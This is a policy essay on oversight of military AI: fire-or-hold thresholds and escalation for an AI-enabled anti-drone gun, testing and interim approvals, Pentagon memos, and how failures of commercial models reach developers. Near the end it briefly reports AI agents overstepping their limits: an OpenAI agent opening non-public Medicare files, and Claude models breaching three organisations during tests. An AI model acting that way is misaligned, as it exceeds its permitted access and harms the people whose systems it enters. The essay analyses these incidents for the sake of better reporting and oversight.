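Suppose a drone with a bomb would kill four people at the base, and a mistaken shot would kill one paramotor pilot. Firing leads to fewer expected deaths if p is above 1 / (1 + 4), or 20 percent. If the shelter alarm reduces the expected deaths from the bomb to one, the threshold rises to 50 percent, which makes holding fire much easier to justify.

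An offensive weapon usually has a higher threshold. Suppose a drone is searching for a missile launcher and finds a long vehicle that might be a bus with twenty people inside. If the drone lets a real launcher go, somebody may find it again tomorrow, and the expected loss might be two lives. The threshold is then 20 / (20 + 2), or about 91 percent, so the drone should hold fire unless it has strong evidence that the vehicle is a launcher.

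These figures can help a staff set the fallback in advance, but no gunner could estimate them during an attack. The model's score cannot be used in place of p, as the paramotor's score of 91 percent showed. The law of war also limits the use of this calculation, since attackers must take feasible steps to verify that a target is military even if firing seems to lead to fewer expected deaths than not firing.

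Offensive and defensive uses can also overlap. Deveraux argues that a planned strike in a place with civilians requires a high level of certainty, while soldiers whose position is about to fall can accept less. There may therefore be good reason to let an offensive weapon continue operating if it was sent to save a surrounded unit. There is little reason to let a gun guarding a base far from any war do so, because almost every unfamiliar object it detects will be harmless.

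A weapon already in flight can't simply wait. Deveraux interprets the Pentagon's stop-or-ask rule as requiring the weapon to return to base or self-destruct if it can't get guidance from an operator, and calls this an extra burden for units that expect poor communications. Either action needs planning, since a weapon that might self-destruct harmlessly over a field could cause harm over a town.

Some weapons act too quickly for a fallback. CNAS gives the example of an air-dropped munition that releases 40 smaller ones, each of which finds and attacks an armoured vehicle within seconds. Supervising them would take 40 operators. Questions about using such a weapon are useful only before the release, and the safeguard afterwards is the limited size of the area the smaller munitions can reach.

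The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, an American weapon that Work also describes, had the opposite problem. It was meant to search 62 square miles for missile launchers, so it had time to contact an operator but no data link to do so. Adding one would have raised the cost and created a new weakness for an enemy to exploit. The Pentagon tested the weapon successfully but never fielded it, because officials thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, particularly on longer searches over larger areas.

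### The cost of delay

The main objection to mandatory escalation is that people may die while a crew waits for permission. Work argues that requiring real-time supervision of every weapon, with the ability to switch it off, would be "neither realistic nor desirable", because commanders might turn to less precise, unguided weapons and do more harm to civilians. Supervising every step in an attack, as he describes, demands far more than calling about an unidentified object. Still, each compulsory call takes time and occupies an officer. According to Hawley, a rule in 2003 that required approval for every Patriot engagement effectively removed the batteries from the war. Defense Secretary Hegseth's order to record delays in counter-drone requests reflects the same concern about lost time.

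A human decision may also be wrong. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Work attributes the mistake to commanders overwhelmed by several simultaneous threats, and thinks better automation might have prevented it. An officer handling calls from eight crews may also be overwhelmed, and he can't see what the gunner sees. Asking him makes sense when he has information she lacks, such as a change to the flight list, or more time to think.

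One reply to the objection is that commanders can delegate authority in advance and require the report afterwards. Paragraph 3 of the specimen order does this. The base commander decides, without time pressure, which conditions justify a shot, and the gunner only has to establish whether they hold. The idea is familiar, because American rules of engagement normally preserve a unit's right of self-defence. But that right depends on believing that the unit faces a threat, and the gunner's belief may come from the gun's incorrect label. The camera check and the flight list give her evidence independent of that label.

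Delegation works less well for situations that nobody foresaw. A list of permitted objects would not cover a new drone design, so the specimen order relies on time, direction, the presence of a person and known flights. But a medical drone carrying blood to the base hospital would satisfy all these conditions if somebody had left it off the flight list.

The objection is convincing when a defensive gun faces a close threat. But a four-minute wait rarely does harm when a staff has planned a strike hours ahead or a sergeant wants to point the gun at passing cars, so the objection gives little reason to waive permission in those cases. It gives even less reason to drop the end-of-shift report, which delays no shot.

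Crews may also start using an emergency power routinely. If the base's gunners decided alone in 3% of flagged cases last month and 60% this month, the drones may be arriving faster, or the officer may have stopped answering. Someone other than the officer would need to read the officer's log of calls and times to find out which.

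## Systems used before full testing or approval

Armed forces sometimes use AI systems before testing is complete. The specimen order for the air-base gun depends on that testing. It relies on the gunner calling the duty officer when the screen shows "unknown type", and engineers can set that warning properly only if they know which types of object the gun met in testing.

American rules treat the following four cases differently. A base that expects an attack might set up an anti-drone gun before anyone has tried it on live drones. A commander might take a gun that passed its tests at air bases and mount it on a truck to protect convoys. Officials might let a base use the gun for ninety days while testing continues. A sergeant might point the gun at a road without asking anyone.

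| Situation | Who may permit use | What somebody must report |
|---|---|---|
| Untested system | Nobody can waive testing under the 2023 directive, but it sets no minimum amount, and an urgent-need waiver can remove the senior review | Accidents, suspected violations and civilian harm, as with any weapon |
| Tested system in a new use | The combatant commander, if the use is consistent with the tests; the senior reviewers, if it takes the gun outside its exemption | The new use itself, before it starts, if it needs a fresh review |
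| Interim approval | The official who would normally approve the system, if tests point to low or manageable risk | The same as for any weapon, plus anything the approval adds |
| Unauthorised use | Nobody, until an official with the authority approves it | A suspected violation of the law of war; otherwise whatever local procedures require |

### Whether a flag can replace a test

Flagging unusual behavior is a poor substitute for testing an AI-enabled gun. A novelty detector must be calibrated on ordinary inputs, and an untested gun may not have a set of them. A gunner would notice if the gun aimed at a gull, but probably not if it labeled one in five hostile drones as friendly at dusk, because nobody would have measured its error rate. Owen Daniels, an analyst at CSET, told Military Times that good testing helps operators understand a system's strengths and limitations. Without test results,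 instructors can't teach operators those limitations.

Some of the earlier test results still apply to the gun on the convoy truck because its model has not changed. But the truck shakes, the camera points up from a street instead of a runway, and kites and power lines are in view. Engineers could use a sudden rise in flags to decide which tests to repeat, but not as evidence that the gun is safe to fire in the meantime.

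Flags are most useful under an interim approval, because the crew's records can add to the testers' results. Suppose testers showed an air-defence gun 60 aircraft with people on board and it labelled none of them hostile. They can then be 95 percent confident that the error rate for such aircraft is below about 5 percent. At a base where the gun sees 40 such aircraft a week, that could still mean up to two errors a week. If the crew log another 300 without an error, which would take less than eight weeks, the upper limit on the error rate falls below 1 percent.

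This calculation works only if somebody checks every label. If crews notice only half of the gun's errors, the same clean log can't rule out an error rate of about 1.4 percent. A log from eight summer weeks also provides no evidence of how the gun performs in snow.

When the sergeant points the gun at the road, the only proper reason to flag it is to stop him. Someone could propose the new use to the base commander afterwards, but the crew's being willing to watch for mistakes would not authorise it.

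### When a new use needs a new legal review

A legal review determines whether an armed force may use a weapon at all, and is separate from testing whether the weapon works. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers consider the weapon's expected normal use, not every possible misuse. The United States, which never ratified the treaty, requires similar reviews under its own policy.

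Article 36 doesn't mention new uses of old weapons. The word "method" probably covers some of them, since it refers to how a force fights. The ICRC's 2006 guide to legal reviews also includes existing weapons modified in a way that alters their function. Neither text specifies how different a use must be to require a review.

A practical test is whether the change could alter the answer to a legal question. Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military target. Moving the gun to another air base with similar traffic affects none of these answers. Allowing it to shoot at people affects at least the last two, because the reviewers considered its effects on plastic drones and its ability to tell one aircraft from another, but not whether it could tell a soldier from a farmer.

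A rifle would not need a new legal review for use in snow, but a gun that uses AI might. The lawyers who reviewed the gun relied on its error rate in tests. If that rate doubles in snow, part of the evidence for their opinion no longer applies, even though nobody has changed the gun or its purpose. A software update can have the same effect.

It would be sensible for lawyers to list the test results their opinion depends on, and for engineers to tell them when those results no longer hold. This goes further than Article 36 requires, and governments may resist it because a model that changes every month could need a legal review every month. A short check would often be enough, though, since most updates would not change the listed results.

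A review also covers only what a state regards as a weapon or a method of warfare. If the Pentagon adopted CSIS's proposal to treat targeting software as a weapon, a program that directs a swarm would need a review separate from the review of the drones.

### The counter-drone memorandum

*Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026 to get counter-drone systems approved and into use faster. "The Department will take down barriers so our warfighters can take down drones," he wrote. The memo covers bases and critical infrastructure in the United States, and it applies to jammers as well as weapons, so many of the systems may contain no learned model.

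The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* summarizes the Pentagon memo. Officials are to use interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when "testing supports low or manageable risk". The trade news site ExecutiveGov says operators can then use the system while officials complete the longer-term documentation. These approvals therefore don't cover wholly untested systems, but neither account gives a minimum amount of testing, a maximum length for an interim approval, or a limit on renewals.

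The memo also prohibits a service from repeating a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. If another service or agency has cleared a system or accepted a test result, officials must use that documentation to speed up approval for commanders who face the same threat.

This will remove a lot of needless repetition, and the standard testing guidelines that the counter-drone task force adopted in March should make results easier to compare. The weak point is that environments differ. A base in Alaska may use the same gun as a base in Arizona, configured and used in the same way against the same quadcopter, but in snow. Officials must decide whether snow is a "material change" and whether it creates a new risk, and without a test in snow they may have no evidence that it does.

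Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days after the lawyers receive the necessary information. If that information includes tests for the intended use, the deadline does not rush the testing. If lawyers have to start without those tests, ten days gives them only enough time to approve a gun based on the manufacturer's description. ExecutiveGov adds that systems that aren't weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review. Skipping extensive review is reasonable for a microphone, but less reasonable for a camera whose labels are used to aim a gun.

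### Escalating delay but not odd behaviour

The memo sets out a detailed duty to escalate delays. Every barrier to approval must have an owner, a timeline and a route for escalation. An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force. If an official doesn't act within thirty days, the person who made the request must notify Hegseth's office. Silence doesn't count as approval, which is sound because the request goes to someone who can answer it.

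None of the published accounts mentions a similar duty for a system that behaves unexpectedly after approval. If the gun turns away from the nearest drone to follow another, for example, they don't say whether the gunner must tell anyone or whether an interim approval lapses. The Pentagon's summary says the memo leaves existing rules on operational use unchanged, so any reporting duties in those rules still apply. It also says the memo doesn't authorise anyone to break the law or compromise public safety.

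The corrected copy of 5 November, which told officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction", does not seem to have filled the gap. According to Vincent, a footnote says the update was made to remove language about a particular deputy general counsel. Completed legal reviews now go through the task force's own legal adviser. The new version also drops a line under which that deputy general counsel would have helped to coordinate a "fielding review". This may only reflect a reorganisation, since the line concerned who would help with the review, not whether one was necessary.

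The paperwork affects what a cautious official will do. An official who refuses a gun because of doubts about it must sign an explanation that goes to a task force set up to speed things up. ExecutiveGov reports that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. That is a fair instruction, but the accounts describe a signed explanation only for refusals, not for approvals.

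Under the memo, the task force keeps a repository of technical data, common hazard assessments, approved mitigation measures and threat intelligence for safety reviews. Hegseth could also order crews to send it every wrong label and unexplained movement, so that a base relying on another base's tests would learn what went wrong there.

American police already have a stricter reporting rule than the one in this memo. The FCC, the federal regulator of radio and telecommunications, describes a new law under which state and local police must report "any mitigation action" against a drone within 48 hours, giving the time, the place and what they did. An officer who jams a hobbyist's drone must file a report even if everything worked. Such a rule wouldn't cover wrong labels that an operator ignored, but it would leave a record of every mistaken engagement.

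In November five departments, including Defense, signed an agreement that gives the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a role in reviewing counter-drone systems. DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026) reports that the FAA will quickly assess the safety of proposed systems and can restrict airspace if it wants more protection. Hegseth said the Pentagon had shown on the southern border that lasers could work "rapidly and safely alongside civilian aviation". The departments did not publish the agreement, so outsiders can't check whether the FAA must also be told about systems that misbehave later.

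### Testing with operational units

Project Agincourt is the Pentagon team preparing the new Autonomous Warfare Command. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in a letter of 19 October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the Pentagon buys in large numbers. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that operational units will help evaluate the systems, but the letter gives no start date for operational testing.

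Early use by soldiers is valuable because they will drop the gun, park it next to a noisy generator and use it in the rain, and will find faults that a careful range team would miss. The letter promises that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". Patriot's soldiers tried the software too late to change much.

Combat performance is a less reliable test because the people who count the hits may not know what was hit. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones and 80 hit something. Video confirms that 60 hit enemy vehicles, but is too blurred to identify what the other 20 hit. If the project counts all 80 as successes, it could expand the use of a system that picks the wrong object up to a quarter of the time. Someone has to review the 20 unidentified strikes, but a unit at war has little reason to spend time on them.

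Results from one region may not transfer to another. West and Strasiser want commanders to choose different mixes of systems because the Pacific and Europe pose different problems. By the same reasoning, a drone's reliability in finding ships in the Pacific is very little evidence that it can find tanks in a Polish village, and sending it there would be a new use.

It also matters who judges the evidence. The National Law Review lists West's office as responsible for developmental testing and a separate body, Joint Task Force Autonomous Warfare, as responsible for operational testing, training and deployment. Field testers would then be colleagues of the people who deploy the system, so they would hear about faults quickly but also be under pressure to keep it in use. A similar command proposed in the Senate would have its own operational test authority, which has the same advantage and problem.

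Vincent reports that a memo of 30 November set deadlines of 4 December for sending implementation guidance to the joint force and 7 January for nominating a commander. The deadlines she lists concern the organisation more than its safety procedures, and none is for a reporting system. The implementation guidance would be a natural place to tell units who receives their reports and who can suspend a trial.

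### The audit of ten projects

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) study of 14 October 2026 gives a rare view of how AI projects inside the Pentagon handle monitoring. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that auditors surveyed ten parts of the department about ten "selected" uses of AI, following a provision in a Senate report. GAO usually uses "selected" for cases it picks by judgement rather than at random. ExecutiveGov doesn't give the criteria, so it is hard to know whether these ten are better or worse run than the rest.

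The projects included tools that identify targets, process surveillance and support tactical decisions. Six officials' teams had identified operational risks, and three officials didn't know whether monitoring would continue after deployment. Four officials told GAO that their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets, according to KJZZ. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction.

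Even if GAO had drawn the ten projects at random, a result of three out of ten would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent of the Pentagon's AI projects. In three projects, though, an official close enough to the work to answer the survey did not know about the monitoring.

The six officials who had identified risks may be the better managers, since a team that reports no risks may not have looked for any. A project is more worrying when its officials know of a risk but not of any plan to monitor it. The published totals don't show whether the same officials gave both answers, so there could be three such projects or none.

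The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give its responsible-AI council a charter and to address the staff shortage. Neither recommendation would require anyone to monitor a particular project. In an earlier review, GAO found that the agencies it examined, including the Department of Defense, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases.

### Delay also kills

In a January speech quoted by KJZZ, Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". A base without a working gun is vulnerable to drone attack while it waits for test results, and deaths in such an attack matter as much as the paramotor pilot's. Officials who delay a weapon seldom have to answer for those deaths.

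An operator can't recognise a departure from limits that nobody has measured. If officials justify using a system before it is fully tested by promising that a human will watch for trouble, they are relying on someone they haven't told what to look for.

Whether using the gun before testing is finished would save lives depends heavily on the threat. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that more testing would take six months. A base near a front expects one drone attack in that time, which would kill four people, and the gun would stop 80 percent of attacks. Waiting would then mean 3.2 more expected deaths from drones. If the gun also meets 50 light aircraft with one person in each, early use saves lives on balance as long as it shoots down fewer than 6.4 percent of them. Testers could be 95 percent confident that the rate is below that after 46 trials without an error.

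At a base in Nebraska that expects such an attack once in ten years, waiting six months would add 0.16 expected deaths. The gun would therefore be ready only if it shot down fewer than 0.32 percent of the aircraft, and testers would need about 935 clean trials to show this. A weapon that is ready for use at the other base may need much more testing before it is ready for this one.

The answer for Nebraska is very different if the attack could be much worse. Devin Kowalski of the FBI told a drone-security forum in November that the government plans for "the worst possible utilization of a drone", such as one carrying explosives or a biological weapon. If an attack would kill 400 people, the acceptable error rate at the quiet base rises to 32 percent, and eight trials without an error would be enough. Much of the disagreement about speed is therefore about how likely and how deadly attacks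 are. Intelligence staff should estimate both openly before anyone argues about testing.

This arithmetic does not help the gunner, because the trials could all have taken place in clear weather. A better remedy is to restrict early use more tightly than full approval would. Until testers have measured more, the base could use the gun only in daylight and inside its own fence, with the gunner approving each target. American policy has instead loosened the limit on distance. *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, a Department of War fact sheet on guidance that Hegseth signed in December 2025, stresses commanders' discretion and, in a passage quoted by The Cipher Brief, says they may extend defensive action beyond the fence line. A gun is more likely to encounter kites, balloons and paramotors there.

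An interim approval should come with a list of untested conditions, such as snow, fog and aircraft with fabric wings. If snow is on the list, a gunner can see that it is snowing and call the duty officer, whereas she can't recognise an error rate that nobody has measured. Testers could write the list in an afternoon, so fear of delay is no reason to leave it out, though it would miss conditions that nobody thought of.

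## Commercial AI models in military use

Untested conditions are harder to list when an armed force buys a model from a company. The company knows how it trained and tested the model, and the force knows what its people ask the model to do, but neither can easily find out what the other knows. Harris and Cho write in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that four AI companies signed Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. By May 2026, the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight technology companies on its classified systems.

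### Two lines of reporting

Suppose an analyst asks a language model which brigade owns the trucks in a photograph. The trucks have no visible markings, but the model names a brigade anyway, as many models do because their answers seldom indicate uncertainty. If she notices that the photograph doesn't support the answer, she has to tell her commander, who may be about to base a plan on it. Somebody should also tell the model's developer, because nobody in her chain of command can retrain the model.

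The commander needs to know within minutes that the answer is unreliable, and little else. The developer can wait a few days but needs the photograph, the exact question, the answer and the version of the model.

The message to the developer may also have to pass through several organisations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) comes from a lawsuit between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. It explains that the Pentagon uses Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partner companies. The analyst's complaint might go to her unit's technical staff, then a programme office, then the platform's owner, and any of them could decide it wasn't worth passing on.

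This line worked in 2025 for a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. According to the district court, once Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with its partners and the government to fix it. But fewer users would think to complain about an invented brigade, because it looks like a useful answer, while anyone can recognise a refusal.

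### What the developer can't see

Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, and it can't access, alter or shut down a model after deployment. Claude Gov includes a program that records a risk score for each prompt, but the district court notes that Anthropic has no access to the scores and that the program can't intervene. Only the customer could act on a high score. The scores probably wouldn't reveal the invented brigade, because they rate the prompt, and the analyst's question was ordinary.

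There is good reason for this secrecy, since an enemy who read a headquarters' questions could work out what it was planning, even without the answers. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports on an instruction that took effect on 8 September and calls for contractual guarantees that government data and prompts will not be shared or used to train models outside the department. The instruction covers software development, but the concern is stronger for intelligence and targeting.

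Developers learn about most failures in military use only if a customer tells them. Anthropic told the court that, apart from the negotiations over usage limits, it had "only ever received positive feedback" from government customers about Claude's performance. This is weak evidence that the model worked well, because Anthropic would have had the same impression if analysts had noticed errors and told only their colleagues. Reports from civilian customers can't make up for the missing ones, since few of those customers ask about military subjects such as brigades.

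Secrecy can also keep military users from telling each other about a model's errors. If ten commands each see the model refer to a nonexistent unit about once every two months, each may dismiss the error as a fluke. A developer with access to the model's answers to all ten would find about five cases in the first month.

### When the model changes

A deployed Claude model doesn't learn from its users. The district court describes it as static, and explains that Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it because it can't be updated like ordinary software. Before each replacement, cloud companies and the Pentagon run security tests and evaluate the new model with prompts that mimic real tasks. They compare its behaviour with earlier baselines and with human responses. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these evaluations.

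The customer has to repeat its tests when a model is replaced, because a new model that is better on average can still be worse at particular tasks. Suppose the old model got 20 of a command's 1,000 test questions wrong and the new one gets 15 wrong. Ten of those 15 may be questions the old model answered correctly. Analysts who spent a year learning to distrust the old model's answers about night photographs may keep checking those answers and miss new errors elsewhere. They need to know which kinds of error have changed, as well as the new total.

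President Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, may make model replacements more frequent. The White House gave agencies 120 days to submit standard testing methods and to revise their purchasing so that they can quickly adopt the most advanced models. A command that needs six weeks to test a model and gets a new one every three months would spend nearly half the year testing.

A static model can also end up outside its tested conditions, because the world changes after training. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, warned of "drift", in which Claude could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. The evidence that deployed models are static addresses this concern about hidden changes to the model. But if two enemy brigades merge in June, a model that finished training in January may still treat them as separate. Its developer can't tell from the unchanged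 model that the army the customer is asking about has changed.

### The supplier terms in NSPM-11

Under NSPM-11, agencies must use contract clauses or other means to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, sums up the demand as no "kill switches" in his part of *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Horowitz.

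As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The White House lets agency heads grant exceptions for up to a year, but they must report each one in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days.

The approval rule keeps the customer's tests relevant, since a supplier can't replace a tested model without approval. It can also delay repairs, because a developer that finds a dangerous fault has to wait for permission to fix it, and the memorandum sets no deadline for an answer. Meanwhile, the commander must decide whether to keep using the model, restrict it or go back to an earlier version.

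The rule also applies when a developer proposes a change to a model, not when it learns of a fault. Suppose a hospital reports that a developer's model invents details in blurred images, and the developer doesn't yet know how to fix this. The developer has no change to submit for approval, so it may never mention the fault to the armed forces that use the same model. The memorandum requires a written report when an agency makes an exception to its contract rules, but not when a model fails.

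Later documents could fill this gap. The memorandum ordered a policy within 90 days for governing AI in national security systems, including "reporting requirements" that it did not specify. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) predicts that the memorandum's principles will probably become contract requirements. Those contracts will have to define "materially modify". A new model would clearly qualify, but changing a content filter on a partner's platform might alter the model's answers just as much.

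The public details of Anthropic's Pentagon terms mostly concern permitted uses. The district court describes a policy that allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The court's description includes no duty for either side to report a failure. During the Pentagon's evaluations, Anthropic's role was limited to responding to feedback and requests.

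The September software instruction is more useful. Harper reports that it requires Pentagon organisations to continuously monitor how AI tools perform in operation and to record which models and versions they used to write or test software. If a developer later reports a fault in one version, a team with this record can find the programs that might be affected.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

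In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic that it must make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept the limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from certain contracts.

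Anthropic limited the Pentagon's use of Claude partly because of what it knew about the model's failures. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the limits reflected the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and the company thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. The district court calls the limits purely contractual, since Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used the model. The company would therefore have learned of a breach only if somebody reported it.

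The Pentagon argued that a supplier must not have a say in operations. Michael wrote that Anthropic had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the company's limits. The district court described this as an offer to permit exceptions, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other restriction on operational decisions.

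Such a call would escalate the decision to the company. The Pentagon had a strong reason to object, since the person answering the phone would know less about the operation than the commander, who might have only ninety seconds to decide. This objection doesn't apply to a report sent to the developer afterwards.

Michael also complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology during active operations. The district court traced this complaint to a remark by an unnamed executive to a software supplier. The record didn't show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law or something else. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company didn't object to that use.

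A developer that hears its model has a new military use should ask whether anyone has tested it for that use. If the question can count as evidence of hostility, other developers may not ask. A commander may reasonably worry that a supplier that asks questions during an operation is about to withdraw support. The contract could reduce both problems by naming people on each side who handle such questions as routine.

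Two courts reached opposite results under different laws. In August the district court ruled mainly for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its public criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court thought it reasonable to fear that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during operations. The court did not require malice on Anthropic's part.

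By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the appeals court found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory push updates. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

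The appeals ruling may discourage reporting because, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court counted past refusals against Anthropic even though the company had resolved them. Another developer might therefore hesitate to put a refusal in writing. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which seventeen former officials also warned of a deterrent effect, saying companies would be deterred from adopting safeguards if any that the Pentagon dislikes could lead to a designation.

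### How quickly developers disclosed incidents in 2026

A civilian case gives some idea of how long disclosure can take. On 18 June 2026, an AI agent built by OpenAI opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August. The Australian government heard about it on 10 September, 84 days after the agent opened the files.

At least 44 of those days passed before OpenAI learned of the incident. The remaining delay was between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August it found out. A deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident could have shortened only the remaining delay.

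On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the incidents dated back to April, so the earliest became public 91 to 120 days after it happened. This doesn't prove that Anthropic was slower than OpenAI, because the Anthropic interval ends with a public announcement, while the Australian interval ends when the affected government heard. Anthropic may have told the three organisations earlier.

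Neither case was military, so no commander was waiting for the models' output. The companies could also investigate their own agents' activity, whereas Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts. In a military case, the commander might learn of a failure within minutes and the developer might never hear of it. Two cases can't establish a typical delay, but they give reason to doubt that a developer will notice its model's failures quickly, even outside classified systems.

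### Civil deadlines and the military exclusion

California, New York and the European Union have written rules on how soon developers must report serious incidents to a public authority.

| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident", such as loss of control over a model that causes death or injury | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
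| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety incident involving an advanced model | 72 hours after the developer determines that it occurred |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice for those models, which is voluntary | The same | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

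The EU AI Act also sets reporting deadlines of 2, 10 or 15 days for high-risk systems, including some used in medicine or policing. The National Law Review reports that an amendment has postponed the main duties for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

These deadlines are stricter than the 2026 timelines, but they apply to fewer events than they might appear to. Opening files without injuring anyone probably wouldn't count as a loss of control under California's definition. If it had counted, OpenAI would have met a 15-day deadline on 10 September only if it had discovered the incident on or after 26 August. It would have missed a 72-hour deadline for any discovery date in August.

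Military use is largely outside these laws. The EU AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private company. The reasons given in its preamble are that national security remains the responsibility of member states and that international law is the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. However, international law doesn't generally require an army to tell a developer about an error by its model, such as naming the wrong brigade.

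The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, so if a company sells a model to both hospitals and armies, the Act still applies to the hospitals' use. A failure in the army's targeting software probably wouldn't have to be reported under the Act, but if the same fault later seriously harmed a patient, the civilian rules could apply. An earlier report from the army might have helped the developer prevent that harm.

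California's law does not cover catastrophic risks that come from lawful federal activity, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A Pentagon contract that prohibits a developer from disclosing an incident could therefore override the state's reporting deadline.

### What a contract could require

Civil law leaves it to the contracting parties whether to report most military failures, so their contract would have to create the duty to report. A clause could require the following (the times are examples):

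| Part | Armed force | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model gives a seriously wrong answer, refuses an approved task or behaves differently from its tests | It learns of a serious fault in a version the force uses, from any customer or its own tests |
| Recipient | A named contact with a security clearance | An office that can warn every military user |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 24 hours, even if there is no fix |
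| Content | Version, type of failure, number of cases and an example | Affected versions, known causes and ways to avoid the fault |
| Fallback | The commander restricts the model, stops using it or returns to an earlier version | Leave the fielded model unchanged until the government approves a fix |
| Record | Prompt, answer and version, kept on the secure network | Test results and a list of known changes in each new version |

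The force could often make an example safe to share. Its staff would replace the real photograph with one of similar unmarked trucks, remove any real names from the question, and run both on the same version of the model. If the model still invented a brigade, they could send the new example to the developer. If the error disappeared, someone with a clearance would have to examine the original inside the secure network.

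A company can get clearance for this level of work, as Anthropic did after 18 months of vetting, but a small one might not be able to wait that long. When even an altered example would reveal too much, the force could still report an error rate, such as the model inventing a unit in 5 of 1,000 answers.

The clause should also state that reporting a fault is not in itself a breach of contract or evidence of a pattern of misconduct. Otherwise a developer might keep quiet to protect its business. The Pentagon would still need the right to end a contract with a company that hid a dangerous fault or repeatedly failed to fix one.

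The developer's duties would be easier to enforce than the armed force's. The Pentagon can cancel a contract if it discovers that a company concealed a fault, but a company is unlikely to object to an unreported failure if it doesn't know the failure happened. The force could partly remedy this by sending the developer a monthly count of failures, even when it is zero, along with the number of answers its staff checked. A count of zero would give the developer some evidence about the model if staff had checked 2,000 answers, but not if they had checked none.
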